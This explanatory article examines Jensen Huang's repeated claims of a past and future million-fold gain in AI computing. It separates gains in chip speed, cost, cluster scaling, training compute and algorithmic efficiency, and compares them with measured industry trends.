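# Jensen Huang's 2024 forecast of another million-fold gain in AI computing

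## What Huang said, and which quantity he meant

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, an American chip company he co-founded in 1993. Nvidia first sold graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, and AI developers now train and run most of their models on its chips.

In 2024 Huang told several audiences that AI computing had improved about a million-fold in ten years and would do so again in the next ten. He applied that number sometimes to the speed of computers, sometimes to the cost of computing, and sometimes to the amount of computing that goes into a model. Over a decade, the gains in these three quantities can easily differ a hundredfold or more, so his exact words matter.

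### Units and growth rates

Engineers measure AI computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.7 times 1.4. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model.

The blogger Ernest Chiang's *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* records, almost word for word, Huang's March 2024 keynote at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. In the keynote, Huang used the example of an OpenAI model with 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He estimated that training it took at least 30 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A GPU that does a quadrillion operations per second would need 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Labs finish in months because they run thousands of GPUs in parallel.

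Training compute can grow without better technology. A lab that buys ten times as many of the same GPUs and runs them for as long gets ten times the training compute for about ten times the money. Each GPU is no faster, and each FLOP costs about the same. Total capacity, meaning the combined speed of all the machines a company or an industry owns, also grows with every purchase.

Gains in speed, cost and energy efficiency can also differ. In June 2024, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, Huang said that adding GPUs to an ordinary computer makes a job run 100 times faster, for three times the power and one and a half times the price. According to Chiang's *Think in Context*, he called this 60 times the performance per dollar, though his figures give 67. The same upgrade is a 100-fold gain in speed, a 67-fold gain in performance per dollar and a 33-fold gain in performance per watt.

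Chips also run faster at lower precision, which means using fewer bits for each number. The FP16 format uses 16 bits and FP4 uses 4. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed, so a comparison of an old chip at FP16 with a new one at FP4 includes a factor of about four from the number format alone.

A million-fold gain in ten years means growth of 3.98 times a year, or a doubling about every six months. Huang usually measures gains against Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which gives a factor of 32 in a decade. But he credits Moore's law with a hundredfold gain in computing per decade at its best, which is 1.58 times a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The table converts his main statements in the same way. Its last column, the ten-year factor, is the yearly rate compounded over ten years.

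| Occasion | What grew, or would grow | Claim | Yearly rate | Ten-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings call, February 2023 | "AI" | Another million-fold in ten years | 3.98 | 1,000,000 |
| Stanford economic summit, March 2024 | Computing power for deep learning | Another million-fold in ten years | 3.98 | 1,000,000 |
| GTC, March 2024 | Computation in Nvidia's systems | 1,000-fold in the past eight years | 2.37 | 5,600 |
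| Computex, June 2024 | Cheapness of computing in one algorithm | Million-fold in the past ten years | 3.98 | 1,000,000 |
| SC24 conference, November 2024 | Cheapness of computing | Million-fold since 2006 | 2.15 | 2,150 |
| SC24 conference, November 2024 | The industry's computing power | Fourfold a year from now on | 4 | 1,050,000 |
| *No Priors* podcast, November 2024 | Performance "at scale" | Double or triple every year | 2 to 3 | 1,024 to 59,049 |
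| Stanford lecture, 2026 | Computing through Nvidia's co-design | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold in the past ten years | 3.16 to 3.98 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |

### The claim before 2024

In his GTC keynote of 22 March 2022, Huang was already using the million-fold figure for past gains, once for computing and once for AI. He said that accelerated computing, Nvidia's term for handing the heavy parts of a program to specialised chips, "has sped up computing by a million X", but that the chips had to work at the scale of a whole data centre and in combination with machine learning. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence* has the same sentence. BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a ‘Million X’ Speedup in AI* (2022) has two variants from the same speech. In one, Nvidia delivered "a million x speedup in AI" over the past decade. In the other, the speedup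 is the compound effect of the company's "full stack approach", which combines its chips, software and algorithms.

The forecast came eleven months later, a year before the speeches that made it well known. On Nvidia's earnings call of 22 February 2023, Huang ended his last answer to the financial analysts by looking ten years ahead: "I believe we're going to accelerate AI by another million x." According to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, he hoped to get there through new chips, interconnects, systems, operating systems, distributed computing algorithms and AI algorithms, and by working with developers on new models.

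The list includes AI algorithms, so the forecast covers more than chips. If a better training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the FLOP, it presumably counts as a tenfold acceleration. Including such gains makes a million-fold increase easier to reach but much harder to check, because someone first has to decide what "the same result" means.

### Dubai, Stanford, San Jose and Taipei

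At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, opened by asking Huang how many GPUs one could buy for $7 trillion, the sum that Sam Altman of OpenAI was reportedly seeking for chip factories. Huang replied that planners must allow for computers getting faster. According to the full transcript, Coconote's *Lecture Notes*, he said that Nvidia had advanced computing and AI "by one million times in the last 10 years", and that whatever demand people expected, they had to consider that computing would meet it "1 million times larger, faster, more efficiently".

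Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says $7 trillion isn't needed for AI* quotes Huang as saying that computers are going to do it "one million times faster [in the next ten years]". The reporter added the bracketed words and dropped "larger" and "more efficiently". Huang gave no period for the second million-fold gain, so the quotation can't be used to hold him to a date, although ten years is a reasonable guess at his meaning given what he had told the analysts a year before. The organisers' press release, World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024), includes only the past million-fold gain and an unquantified promise of faster and more efficient computing.

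His next answer in Dubai is a slight clue to which quantity he meant. He said that when something improves a million times while its cost, space and energy do not grow a million times, the technology has become more democratic. That sounds like performance for a given cost, which a bigger budget would not increase.

Huang spoke in early March at the economic summit of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research; SIEPR (2024) posted the recording on 7 March. SIEPR's article on the event, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, gives the clearest short form of the forecast, that in about ten years "the computational capabilities of AI systems will be a million times bigger". The institute printed this without quotation marks, as a paraphrase. Bu (2024), in *老黄:未来 10 年算力提高 100 万倍,对手芯片免费也比不过英伟达!*, gives a much fuller text, but the English here is translated back from Chinese, so the sense is more reliable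 than the wording. The moderator, the economist John Shoven, asked what Nvidia's chips of 2029 would make possible. Huang answered for ten years instead of five. He said Nvidia planned to raise the computing power of deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI) by another million times, and that AI systems would then learn continuously, whereas today they learn first and are used afterwards.

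A few sentences later, Huang applied the million-fold figure to cost, saying that all this would happen when computing power was a million times cheaper. The past million-fold gain he cited in the same talk was also a fall in cost, over ten years. The two versions of the forecast agree only if total spending stays flat, since a million times more computing at a millionth of the price per unit costs the same. Huang argued that spending would not stay flat, because people who can compute almost for free think of new things to compute. He put the growth in demand at a trillion-fold per decade, against a million-fold for computing power. Nobody can take that ratio literally, since it would require a million times as many machines.

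Huang did not make the forecast in his GTC keynote in San Jose on 18 March, where one would most expect to find it, nor did he claim a past million-fold gain there. *Jensen Huang unveils new Nvidia super-chip before robots come onstage* (King, 2024) covered the keynote that day. According to Chiang, Huang claimed 1,000 times more computation in eight years and added that there were "two more years to go" before the comparison with Moore's law covered a full decade. At the same pace, the gain over the full decade would be about 5,600 times.

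He did say that language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had been "effectively doubling every six months". That pace gives a million-fold gain in a decade, though he did not do the multiplication. He also left it unclear what was doubling. He then explained that a model with twice the parameters needs twice the training data, and therefore four times the training compute. If the parameters were doubling every six months, training compute would be growing sixteenfold a year, and a trillion-fold in a decade.

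At Computex in June, Huang repeated his claim of a past million-fold gain in its most careful form. He said that over ten years Nvidia had driven down the marginal cost of computing (the cost of one more unit of it) "in one particular algorithm, by a million times". He did not name the algorithm, but he moved straight on to training language models, so he probably meant deep learning. The claim covered only past gains, and a separate chart in the same keynote showed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years for the chips. Earlier in the evening he had joked about his own savings figures that "CEO math is not accurate but it is correct", so the later figures may also be approximate.

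### Three million-folds in one speech

In November 2024, Huang spoke at SC24, the annual supercomputing conference, in Atlanta. UniScribe's full transcript shows that he used the million-fold figure three times in under five minutes, each time for a different quantity.

Huang began with cost, saying that Nvidia had driven down the cost of computing "by a million fold" since the start of CUDA, the software platform programmers use to run general computations on its GPUs. The figure also appears in Nvidia's own account of the address, *AI Will Drive Scientific Breakthroughs, NVIDIA CEO Says at SC24*. CUDA dates from 2006, so the drop took 18 years, at about 2.15-fold a year. Eight months earlier, at Stanford, he had said that the cost fell by the same factor in ten years. Both can be true if the Stanford figure applied to deep learning and the Atlanta one to computing in general. His qualifier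 at Computex suggests this, though he never drew the distinction himself.

Huang then said that Nvidia's library of deep-learning routines had enabled a "1 million-fold scaling of large language models over the past decade". He could have meant scaling in parameters or in training compute, though training compute is more likely. Either way, the figure includes the effect of all the extra GPUs that the labs bought.

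The third million-fold figure was the forecast. Huang said that "The industry's current trajectory scales computing power four-fold annually", which he projected to a million-fold increase over a decade. For comparison, he said Moore's law had delivered a hundredfold increase. The sentence before the forecast was about scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing. "Computing power" therefore most naturally means the computing that developers put into their models, at first in training and, as he went on to say, increasingly in inference, the running of a finished model. The claim is about the industry as a whole and extrapolates what it was already doing. For Nvidia he promised only a faster roadmap, "to keep pace with training and inference scaling demands", which a company can do by selling many more chips.

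Huang had described his expectations for Nvidia's technology on the podcast *No Priors* that same month. Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang* (2024) has the English transcript. He said the hope for the next ten years was to "double or triple performance every year at scale, not at chip", and so to cut both cost and energy by a factor of two or three every year. He called this "some kind of a hyper Moore's Law curve". Tripling performance every year for ten years would multiply it by 59,049, about a seventeenth of a million-fold gain. Doubling it every year would multiply it by 1,024, about a thousandth of a million-fold gain.

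The two November statements are consistent if higher spending makes up the difference. If computing power grows fourfold a year while the cost per unit of computing falls by a factor of two or three, spending must rise by between a third and 100% every year for ten years. On this reading, the million-fold forecast is partly about technology and partly about how much Nvidia's customers will buy.

### Later versions

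Huang was no more precise in June 2025, when he opened London Tech Week with the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and said that AI had "advanced 1 million times" in ten years. Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'* noted that he did not say whether he meant hardware or software, and guessed that he meant hardware.

Huang's March 2026 conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast is more useful, because he separated the number of machines from the speedup. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he said Nvidia needs what it calls co-design, the joint design of chips, networks, software and algorithms, because customers want a speedup greater than the number of computers they add. In his example, they add 10,000 computers and want the work to go "a million times faster", so better engineering would have to supply the remaining factor of 100.

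Another later version comes from a 2026 lecture to the Stanford course CS153, where Huang for once gave the past gain as a range. He said co-design had brought a million-fold gain in ten years, then corrected this to "somewhere between 100,000x and 1,000,000x" and added that with numbers that big, "it really doesn't matter". The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years* quotes the passage and compares it with a tenfold gain from Moore's law over the same decade, whereas Huang had used a hundredfold in 2024. His range is narrow in yearly terms, from 3.16-fold to 3.98-fold, but over ten years its two ends differ by a factor of ten, or about 20 months of progress at the faster rate.

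## How the past million-fold can be rebuilt from chips, systems and algorithms

Nvidia does not seem to have published a full derivation of its million-fold figure. The closest is *Mega Factor*, a 2021 company blog post that splits the gain among three forces. Accelerated computing had brought a 1,000-fold gain over ten years, through five generations of GPUs and the software that runs on them. Scaling, or spreading one job over a whole data centre, had brought a gain of nearly 100,000-fold.

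Nvidia gave no overall number for AI, the remaining force, only examples from science. In one, deep learning helped researchers simulate 305 million atoms for a millisecond, whereas the best simulation 15 years earlier had covered a million atoms for 20 nanoseconds. In another, neural networks combined with physics equations sped up traditional simulations 1,000-fold. These gains come from using AI in place of older scientific software, so they can't explain how much faster or cheaper AI itself became.

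Multiplying the remaining figures, 1,000 and 100,000, gives 100 million, a hundred times the million-fold gain. The two figures overlap because Nvidia's scaling example already includes the faster chips.

### From a month to half a minute

The example is ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition model. In 2015 a single GPU of Nvidia's Kepler generation took nearly a month to train it. By 2021 Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer, needed less than half a minute. A 30-day month has about 86,000 half-minutes, which is where "nearly 100,000x" comes from. But Selene had thousands of GPUs, all of the newer Ampere generation.

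Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long a system takes to train a fixed model to a fixed accuracy, can be used to roughly separate the gain per GPU from the gain from using more GPUs. In a 2021 round, NVIDIA trained ResNet-50 in 21 seconds on a large cluster of Ampere A100 chips. The company also timed a server with eight A100s and multiplied by eight, which gave an estimated 233 minutes for a single GPU. If the Kepler chip took a 30-day month, one A100 was about 185 times faster, including the benefit of better software. Spreading the job over the cluster made it another 670 times faster. NVIDIA's *MLPerf v1.0 Training Benchmarks*, from the previous round, gives a similar split of about 197 and 550.

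Nvidia's write-up of the 21-second run omits the number of GPUs. Selene had a total of 4,480. Narasimhan's *NVIDIA, Partners Show Leading AI Performance and Versatility in MLPerf* gives 4,216 for the same model in the following round. If the earlier run used a similar number, over 4,000 times as many chips produced a 670-fold speedup, and each chip did about a sixth of the useful work it would have done in a small server.

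The loss has two main causes. Thousands of GPUs each get only a few images at a time, so they finish a step in 8 to 10 milliseconds, and any delay in coordinating them takes up a large share of the run. Training in larger batches also takes more total work. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), increasing the batch size from about 4,000 images to about 16,000 can raise the computation for ResNet-50 by 30%.

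This loss matters for the version of Huang's claim about cost. The Kepler run took about 720 GPU-hours, the 21-second run about 25 and the eight-GPU server just under 4. So training at top speed took about 29 times fewer GPU-hours than in 2015, and training on the eight-GPU server took 185 times fewer. Neither figure accounts for the higher price of the newer chips.

In 2019 NVIDIA reported that a cluster of V100s, the generation before the A100, had trained ResNet-50 in 80 seconds. A single server with eight V100s had once needed eight hours. The 360-fold speedup came from more chips, a better network and better software, without a new generation of chip.

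### Dally's thousandfold gain on one chip

Nvidia has explained the 1,000-fold gain from chips in much more detail. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, presented *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) in August 2023 at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip engineers. He compared the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. He attributed the gain to four factors, which multiply to exactly 1,000.

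- **Number formats, about 16-fold.** The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones. A circuit for multiplying short numbers is much smaller and uses far less energy. On Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2.
- **Complex instructions, about 12.5-fold.** A chip spends energy on fetching and decoding each instruction before it does any arithmetic. Dally put that overhead at 30 picojoules, which is 20 times the cost of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. Newer chips have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which cuts the overhead to about a fifth of the arithmetic.
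- **Manufacturing process, about 2.5-fold.** This is the gain from smaller transistors, as Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one.
- **Sparsity, about twofold.** The chip skips zeros, provided that at least two in every group of four numbers are zero.

Manufacturing contributed strikingly little, given that engineers got most of their gains under Moore's law from shrinking transistors. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's written account of the talk, Merritt presents the other factors as the replacement for those gains. "Huang's law" is the claim that the AI performance of Nvidia's chips grows much faster than Moore's law predicts.

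Dally's figures are advertised peaks for inference on a single chip, so they don't show that training became 1,000 times faster. The A100's 185-fold lead over Kepler on ResNet-50 is closer to a measurement of real work, although that comparison ends one generation earlier.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, later extended the comparison to Blackwell, the generation Nvidia announced in 2024. He gave a 5,000-fold gain in speed over 12 years but only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency. If efficiency here means work per unit of energy, the new chip draws about four times as much power as the one from 12 years earlier. He raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for manufacturing to 3, and added a twofold gain from "die size", which means more silicon.

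### The Computex chart, like for like

Huang's Computex chart of "AI FLOPS" shows a similar gain, but in eight years. According to Chiang, Huang put Moore's law at perhaps 40 to 60 times over such a period. Tom's Hardware reports that the chart's figures rise from 19 TFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) at FP16 for the P100 of 2016 to about 20,000 TFLOPS at FP4 for Blackwell's B200. The ratio is about 1,050, not the "20,000 times" that the outlet printed.

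The 20,000 figure also assumes sparsity, which the P100 did not have. The shorter numbers account for about a fourfold gain and sparsity for a twofold gain. A like-for-like comparison therefore divides the 1,050-fold gain by eight, which leaves about 130-fold in eight years, or 1.84-fold a year.

A Blackwell GPU consists of two dies joined by a fast link, each about as large as the manufacturer, TSMC, can make, so the like-for-like gain per die is about 66-fold. The Decoder put the rise in price per GPU over the same eight years at 7.5-fold, which would make the like-for-like gain per dollar only about 18-fold.

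How much to subtract for number formats is debatable. Dally credited the move from 32 bits to 8 with a 16-fold gain, because smaller circuits leave room for more of them. The usual rule, that performance doubles each time the number of bits halves, gives only a fourfold gain. Removing the effects of formats and sparsity reduces Dally's 1,000-fold gain to about 31-fold by his own accounting and about 125-fold by the usual rule. The like-for-like figure for the Computex chart follows the usual rule, which attributes more of the gain to Nvidia's other engineering.

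In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) say they think gains from shorter number formats should not count. They object that Huang's law mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, even though chips can do less with the shorter ones. They say this makes the estimate of progress nearly double their own, and they find it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

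The reply is that the speedup is real if a model works as well in 4 bits as in 16, because users care about how good the model is, not how many bits each number has. There is fair evidence for this in inference. Dally reported that a test chip using 4-bit numbers ran the language model BERT with negligible loss of accuracy. Training is harder, because it depends on many tiny corrections that short numbers can round away. But in 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on ten trillion tokens (pieces of words), with most of the arithmetic in a 4-bit format, and got results close to those of an 8-bit run.

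The reply holds for past gains, though the dates matter. In November 2024, Dally's slides listed a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at 720,000 TFLOPS for training and 1.4 million for inference. The training figure works out to 10,000 TFLOPS per GPU, which is the FP8 speed. Nvidia was therefore not yet counting on FP4 for training, and the fair training comparison with the P100 was about 530-fold. The case for counting sparsity is weaker, since a model without the required pattern of zeros gains nothing from it.

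### What networks and software add

At Computex, Huang preferred to compare racks of GPUs rather than single chips. He said a new 72-GPU rack had 45 times the AI FLOPS of the previous eight-GPU system and used ten times the power. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, and each delivers five times the TFLOPS (20,000, up from 4,000). Within that fivefold gain, moving from FP8 to FP4 accounts for one doubling and adding a second die for another, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for everything else in the chip.

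A peak figure like this reflects little of the network's contribution, which is to keep the chips from waiting for each other. During training, GPUs must constantly add up their partial results and share the total. Nvidia's SHARP technology does some of the adding inside the network switches, so less data has to travel. In the earlier 2021 round, SHARP made Nvidia's largest BERT run 17% faster. CUDA Graphs made the same run 1.7 times faster on 4,096 GPUs by letting the GPU launch a long sequence of operations at once instead of waiting for the main processor to start each one.

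These gains are large at scale because spreading work across many chips wastes much of their capacity. On 3D U-Net, a model for medical images, Nvidia used 100 servers and got only 9.7 times the speed of one. Larger models usually lose less. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 to the benchmark's target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. CoreWeave called this scaling "near-linear", though four times the chips gave 2.7 times the speed.

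Software also improves a chip after its release. Dally's 2023 slides show gains of up to 2.5-fold on A100s already in use. Software's contribution can be overstated, though. Narasimhan, in *Cloud Service, OEMs Raise the Bar on AI Training with NVIDIA AI*, credited software with a gain of over fivefold on A100s in 18 months. Nvidia's engineers reported a gain of at most 2.1-fold per chip over a similar period, and 5.3-fold only for the largest runs, which could use more chips.

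Narasimhan reported a 23-fold gain on MLPerf in three and a half years from all of Nvidia's improvements combined, including larger clusters. Ten years at that pace would give a gain of less than 8,000-fold.

One of Huang's figures at Computex comes close to a million-fold pace. He said the energy needed to generate a token with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, had fallen 45,000-fold in eight years, while the energy needed to train it had fallen 350-fold. The starting point was presumably calculated rather than measured, because GPT-4 did not exist in 2016 and Huang himself called running it on chips of that age practically impossible. A chip performs especially badly on a model far too large for it, so the 45,000-fold figure is a better measure of gains on GPT-4 than of gains in AI computing generally.

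| What improved | Years | Gain | Yearly rate | Ten-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak inference speed of one chip (Dally, 2023) | 10 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| Peak speed of one GPU (Computex chart) | 8 | 1,050 | 2.39 | 6,000 |
| The same, like for like | 8 | 130 | 1.84 | 450 |
| The same, like for like and per die | 8 | 66 | 1.69 | 190 |
| The same, like for like and per dollar | 8 | 18 | 1.43 | 36 |
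| ResNet-50 training speed per GPU, with software | 6 | 185 | 2.39 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia's MLPerf results, with larger clusters | 3.5 | 23 | 2.45 | 7,800 |
| Energy efficiency of training GPT-4 | 8 | 350 | 2.08 | 1,500 |
| Energy efficiency of running GPT-4 | 8 | 45,000 | 3.82 | 655,000 |

The ResNet-50 rate overstates the pace of progress because the Kepler design was already three years old in 2015. Measured over the eight years between the two chip designs, the rate is about 1.9-fold a year.

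### Bigger jobs and better methods

According to Insider Monkey, Huang said on the February 2023 earnings call that Nvidia and its partners had made the processing of large language models a million times faster. He also said that work that would once have taken a couple of months now took about ten days. That is about a sixfold speedup, while a million-fold speedup would cut two months to about five seconds.

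The two statements can both be true only if the job grew about 170,000-fold. This is plausible, since Dally's 2024 slides show the computation used to train a leading model growing 3.8-fold a year since 2012, or about 630,000-fold in a decade. But the labs handled those bigger jobs partly by buying many more GPUs, so the example can't show that the technology alone improved a million-fold.

Huang also credited better algorithms and models, whose contribution researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Dally's example was Minitron, a language model that Nvidia made by cutting down a larger one and then training the result to imitate the original. Minitron scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 3 on all four kinds of test in Dally's comparison, and its training took 0.4 trillion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3. This 37-fold difference overstates the saving in data because it leaves out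 the tokens used to train the larger model.

### Who earned the million

A million-fold gain is not hard to reach with these pieces. Dally's 1,000-fold gain per chip times the 670-fold gain from the ResNet-50 cluster is 670,000, so better methods need to add only a factor of 1.5. If the gain per chip is instead the like-for-like figure of 450 for a decade, the product is about 300,000 and better methods must add a factor of about three. This estimate is rough because it combines peak speeds with a training run on one small model, but it probably resembles what Huang had in mind. Merritt, in *Wide Horizons*, likewise describes the gains on single GPUs as only part of a story that includes "million-x advances in scaling to data-center-sized supercomputers".

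Without the extra chips, better methods would have to provide a 1,000-fold gain on Dally's figures, or more than 2,000-fold on a like-for-like comparison.

Huang's "we" on the earnings call covers several groups besides Nvidia. Nvidia deserves credit for making large clusters work, which took years of effort on networks and software. But its customers paid for the additional GPUs, TSMC supplied the smaller transistors, and researchers at many other organisations invented much of what made the models better.

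After Huang's remark in London in June 2025, Tom's Hardware pointed to the size of new systems, because the gain on a single GPU was nowhere near a million-fold. Its example was the 200,000 Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) that Elon Musk's company xAI was running, and it allowed that hardware had become a million times more powerful "to some degree". Measured this way, the gain depends on which two systems are compared, since a buyer who can afford 1,000 times as many chips, each 1,000 times faster, has a million-fold gain.

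## How the claim compares with measured trends

Of the hardware trends that researchers have measured over several years, only the training compute of leading models has kept growing at a rate of a million-fold per decade. Developers achieved most of that growth by spending more. Single chips, large clusters and the world's total stock of AI computing have all grown more slowly.

### Single chips

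Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected the peak speeds of 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to them. FP16 speed grew by 62% a year, or by 73% with sparsity. These rates compound to about 125-fold and 240-fold in a decade. They put Huang's law, as shown in the Computex chart, at 138% a year, or about 5,800-fold a decade. They call this an overestimate, partly because the chart covers only five GPUs.

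Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had earlier estimated a much lower rate of 36% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade. Its analyses covered 170 devices of many types from several makers, so chips that few AI developers use strongly influenced the trend.

Epoch also fitted separate trends to two kinds of arithmetic unit. Nvidia's GPUs have ordinary units, which work on single numbers, and since 2017 most have also had tensor units, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Neither trend includes the jump in speed from ordinary units to tensor units. The MIT team fitted a single trend, using the tensor speed for every chip that had one, because the two kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip.

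The MIT method seems better for judging Huang's claim about the past, since Nvidia's customers did benefit from that leap. But Nvidia could make the leap only once, so the 62% rate is a less reliable guide to the future.

The MIT figure also includes a small gain from moving to a smaller number format, the kind of gain the team objects to counting in Huang's law. Nvidia's chips had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the team used 32-bit speeds for those years. The team defends this by saying that the old chips did run 16-bit work at those speeds. Removing the gain from that one halving of the number format would lower the yearly rate to roughly 56%.

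All these figures are theoretical peaks, which a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. The rate at which a GPU can fetch data from its memory grew by only 23% a year, or about eightfold in a decade, so the speed of programs that move a lot of data rose much less than peak speed.

Performance per dollar is the relevant measure for Huang's claim about cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew by 41% a year at FP16, although they had no reliable launch price for about a third of the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, puts the growth at 49% a year since 2023 for all AI chips, after inflation. In Epoch's data, a dollar bought hardly any more performance until mid-2024, then about twice as much once Blackwell chips made up most of the spending.

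If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 49% a year, computing becomes 54 times cheaper in a decade. A million-fold fall in cost would need a further factor of nearly 20,000 from shorter number formats and better software, networks and algorithms.

### Clusters and the world's total

The performance of AI clusters grows faster than that of individual chips because cluster owners also buy more chips. Superintelligence's newsletter article *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarises an Epoch study, which found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold. Performance per chip therefore grew about 1.6-fold a year.

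More recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre grew 3.3-fold a year between August 2024 and mid-2026. This estimate is rough because it rests on only ten record-holders, and Epoch inferred most sites' capacity from their power supply, using satellite images and permits. When Epoch varied the data to reflect these uncertainties, it got annual rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Over ten years, the lowest rate would produce 4,000-fold growth and the highest 12 million-fold. The range includes Huang's fourfold rate, which the record is too short to rule out.

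The total stock of AI computing power matters more for his forecast, which was about the whole industry. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reports that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow no faster than that. Epoch also sees signs of a further slowdown, but considers them statistically insignificant and says they may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

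Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, faster than Huang's rate. Computing capacity measured by peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold over the same year. This supports Nvidia's argument that peak speeds leave out much of what its engineers improve, although a single year is weak evidence for a ten-year forecast.

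### Training compute

In 2024 Epoch estimated that the training compute of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, was growing four- to fivefold a year. At SC24, Huang gave the "current trajectory" as fourfold a year. Nvidia does not seem to have cited Epoch for this figure, and it had a similar one of its own, 3.8-fold a year, on Dally's slides. Epoch has since raised its estimate to fivefold a year for the period from 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold.

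Epoch AI's data support the past million-fold gain if it refers to training compute. Epoch finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which compounds to 2.7 million-fold in a decade. Its database lists 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP for a language model that Johns Hopkins University published in September 2010. In March 2024, Huang estimated 3 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's model, about 560 million times as much. That increase over thirteen and a half years also works out to about 4.4-fold a year.

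For a million-fold gain between 2014 and 2024, a leading model of 2014 must have taken no more than 3 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A Kepler GPU with the speed Dally gives for the K20X would have needed nearly three months at full speed to do this. One Kepler GPU trained ResNet-50 in a month in 2015, which is about 10^19 FLOP at most. Huang's figure for the OpenAI model is roughly three million times as large. Some models of the time were larger than ResNet-50, so the ratio between leading models may have been closer to one million.

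Most of this growth came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, computing per dollar rises only about 1.4-fold, which fits the chip figures. Part of the extra spending pays for longer runs, since Epoch AI found that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Over ten years, spending would grow about 280,000-fold and computing per dollar about 35-fold at these rates.

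### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With this scale, they could compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

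They then split each model's capability, *C*, into a part due to computing and a part due to better methods:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share methods and data and differ mainly in size, so differences in their capability come mostly from computing. The average *k* was 0.168.

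Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. To match that by increasing training compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The result is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k* and each family had only four models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the researchers could not explain why. Their full range for the yearly gain runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

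An older estimate is much lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, halved every 16 months. That is a gain of 1.68-fold a year, or about 180-fold in a decade, while sixfold a year would give about 60 million-fold. The two studies cover different tasks and periods, but the gap between them leaves the contribution of algorithms to Huang's million-fold gain very uncertain.

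Multiplying the sixfold gain from algorithms by the fivefold growth in training compute gives a thirtyfold improvement in AI per year, but the two may not be independent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods save little or no compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, the same method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Some of the measured gain from algorithms may therefore exist only because developers moved to bigger runs. Ho and colleagues assumed that the gain was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test whether it varied.

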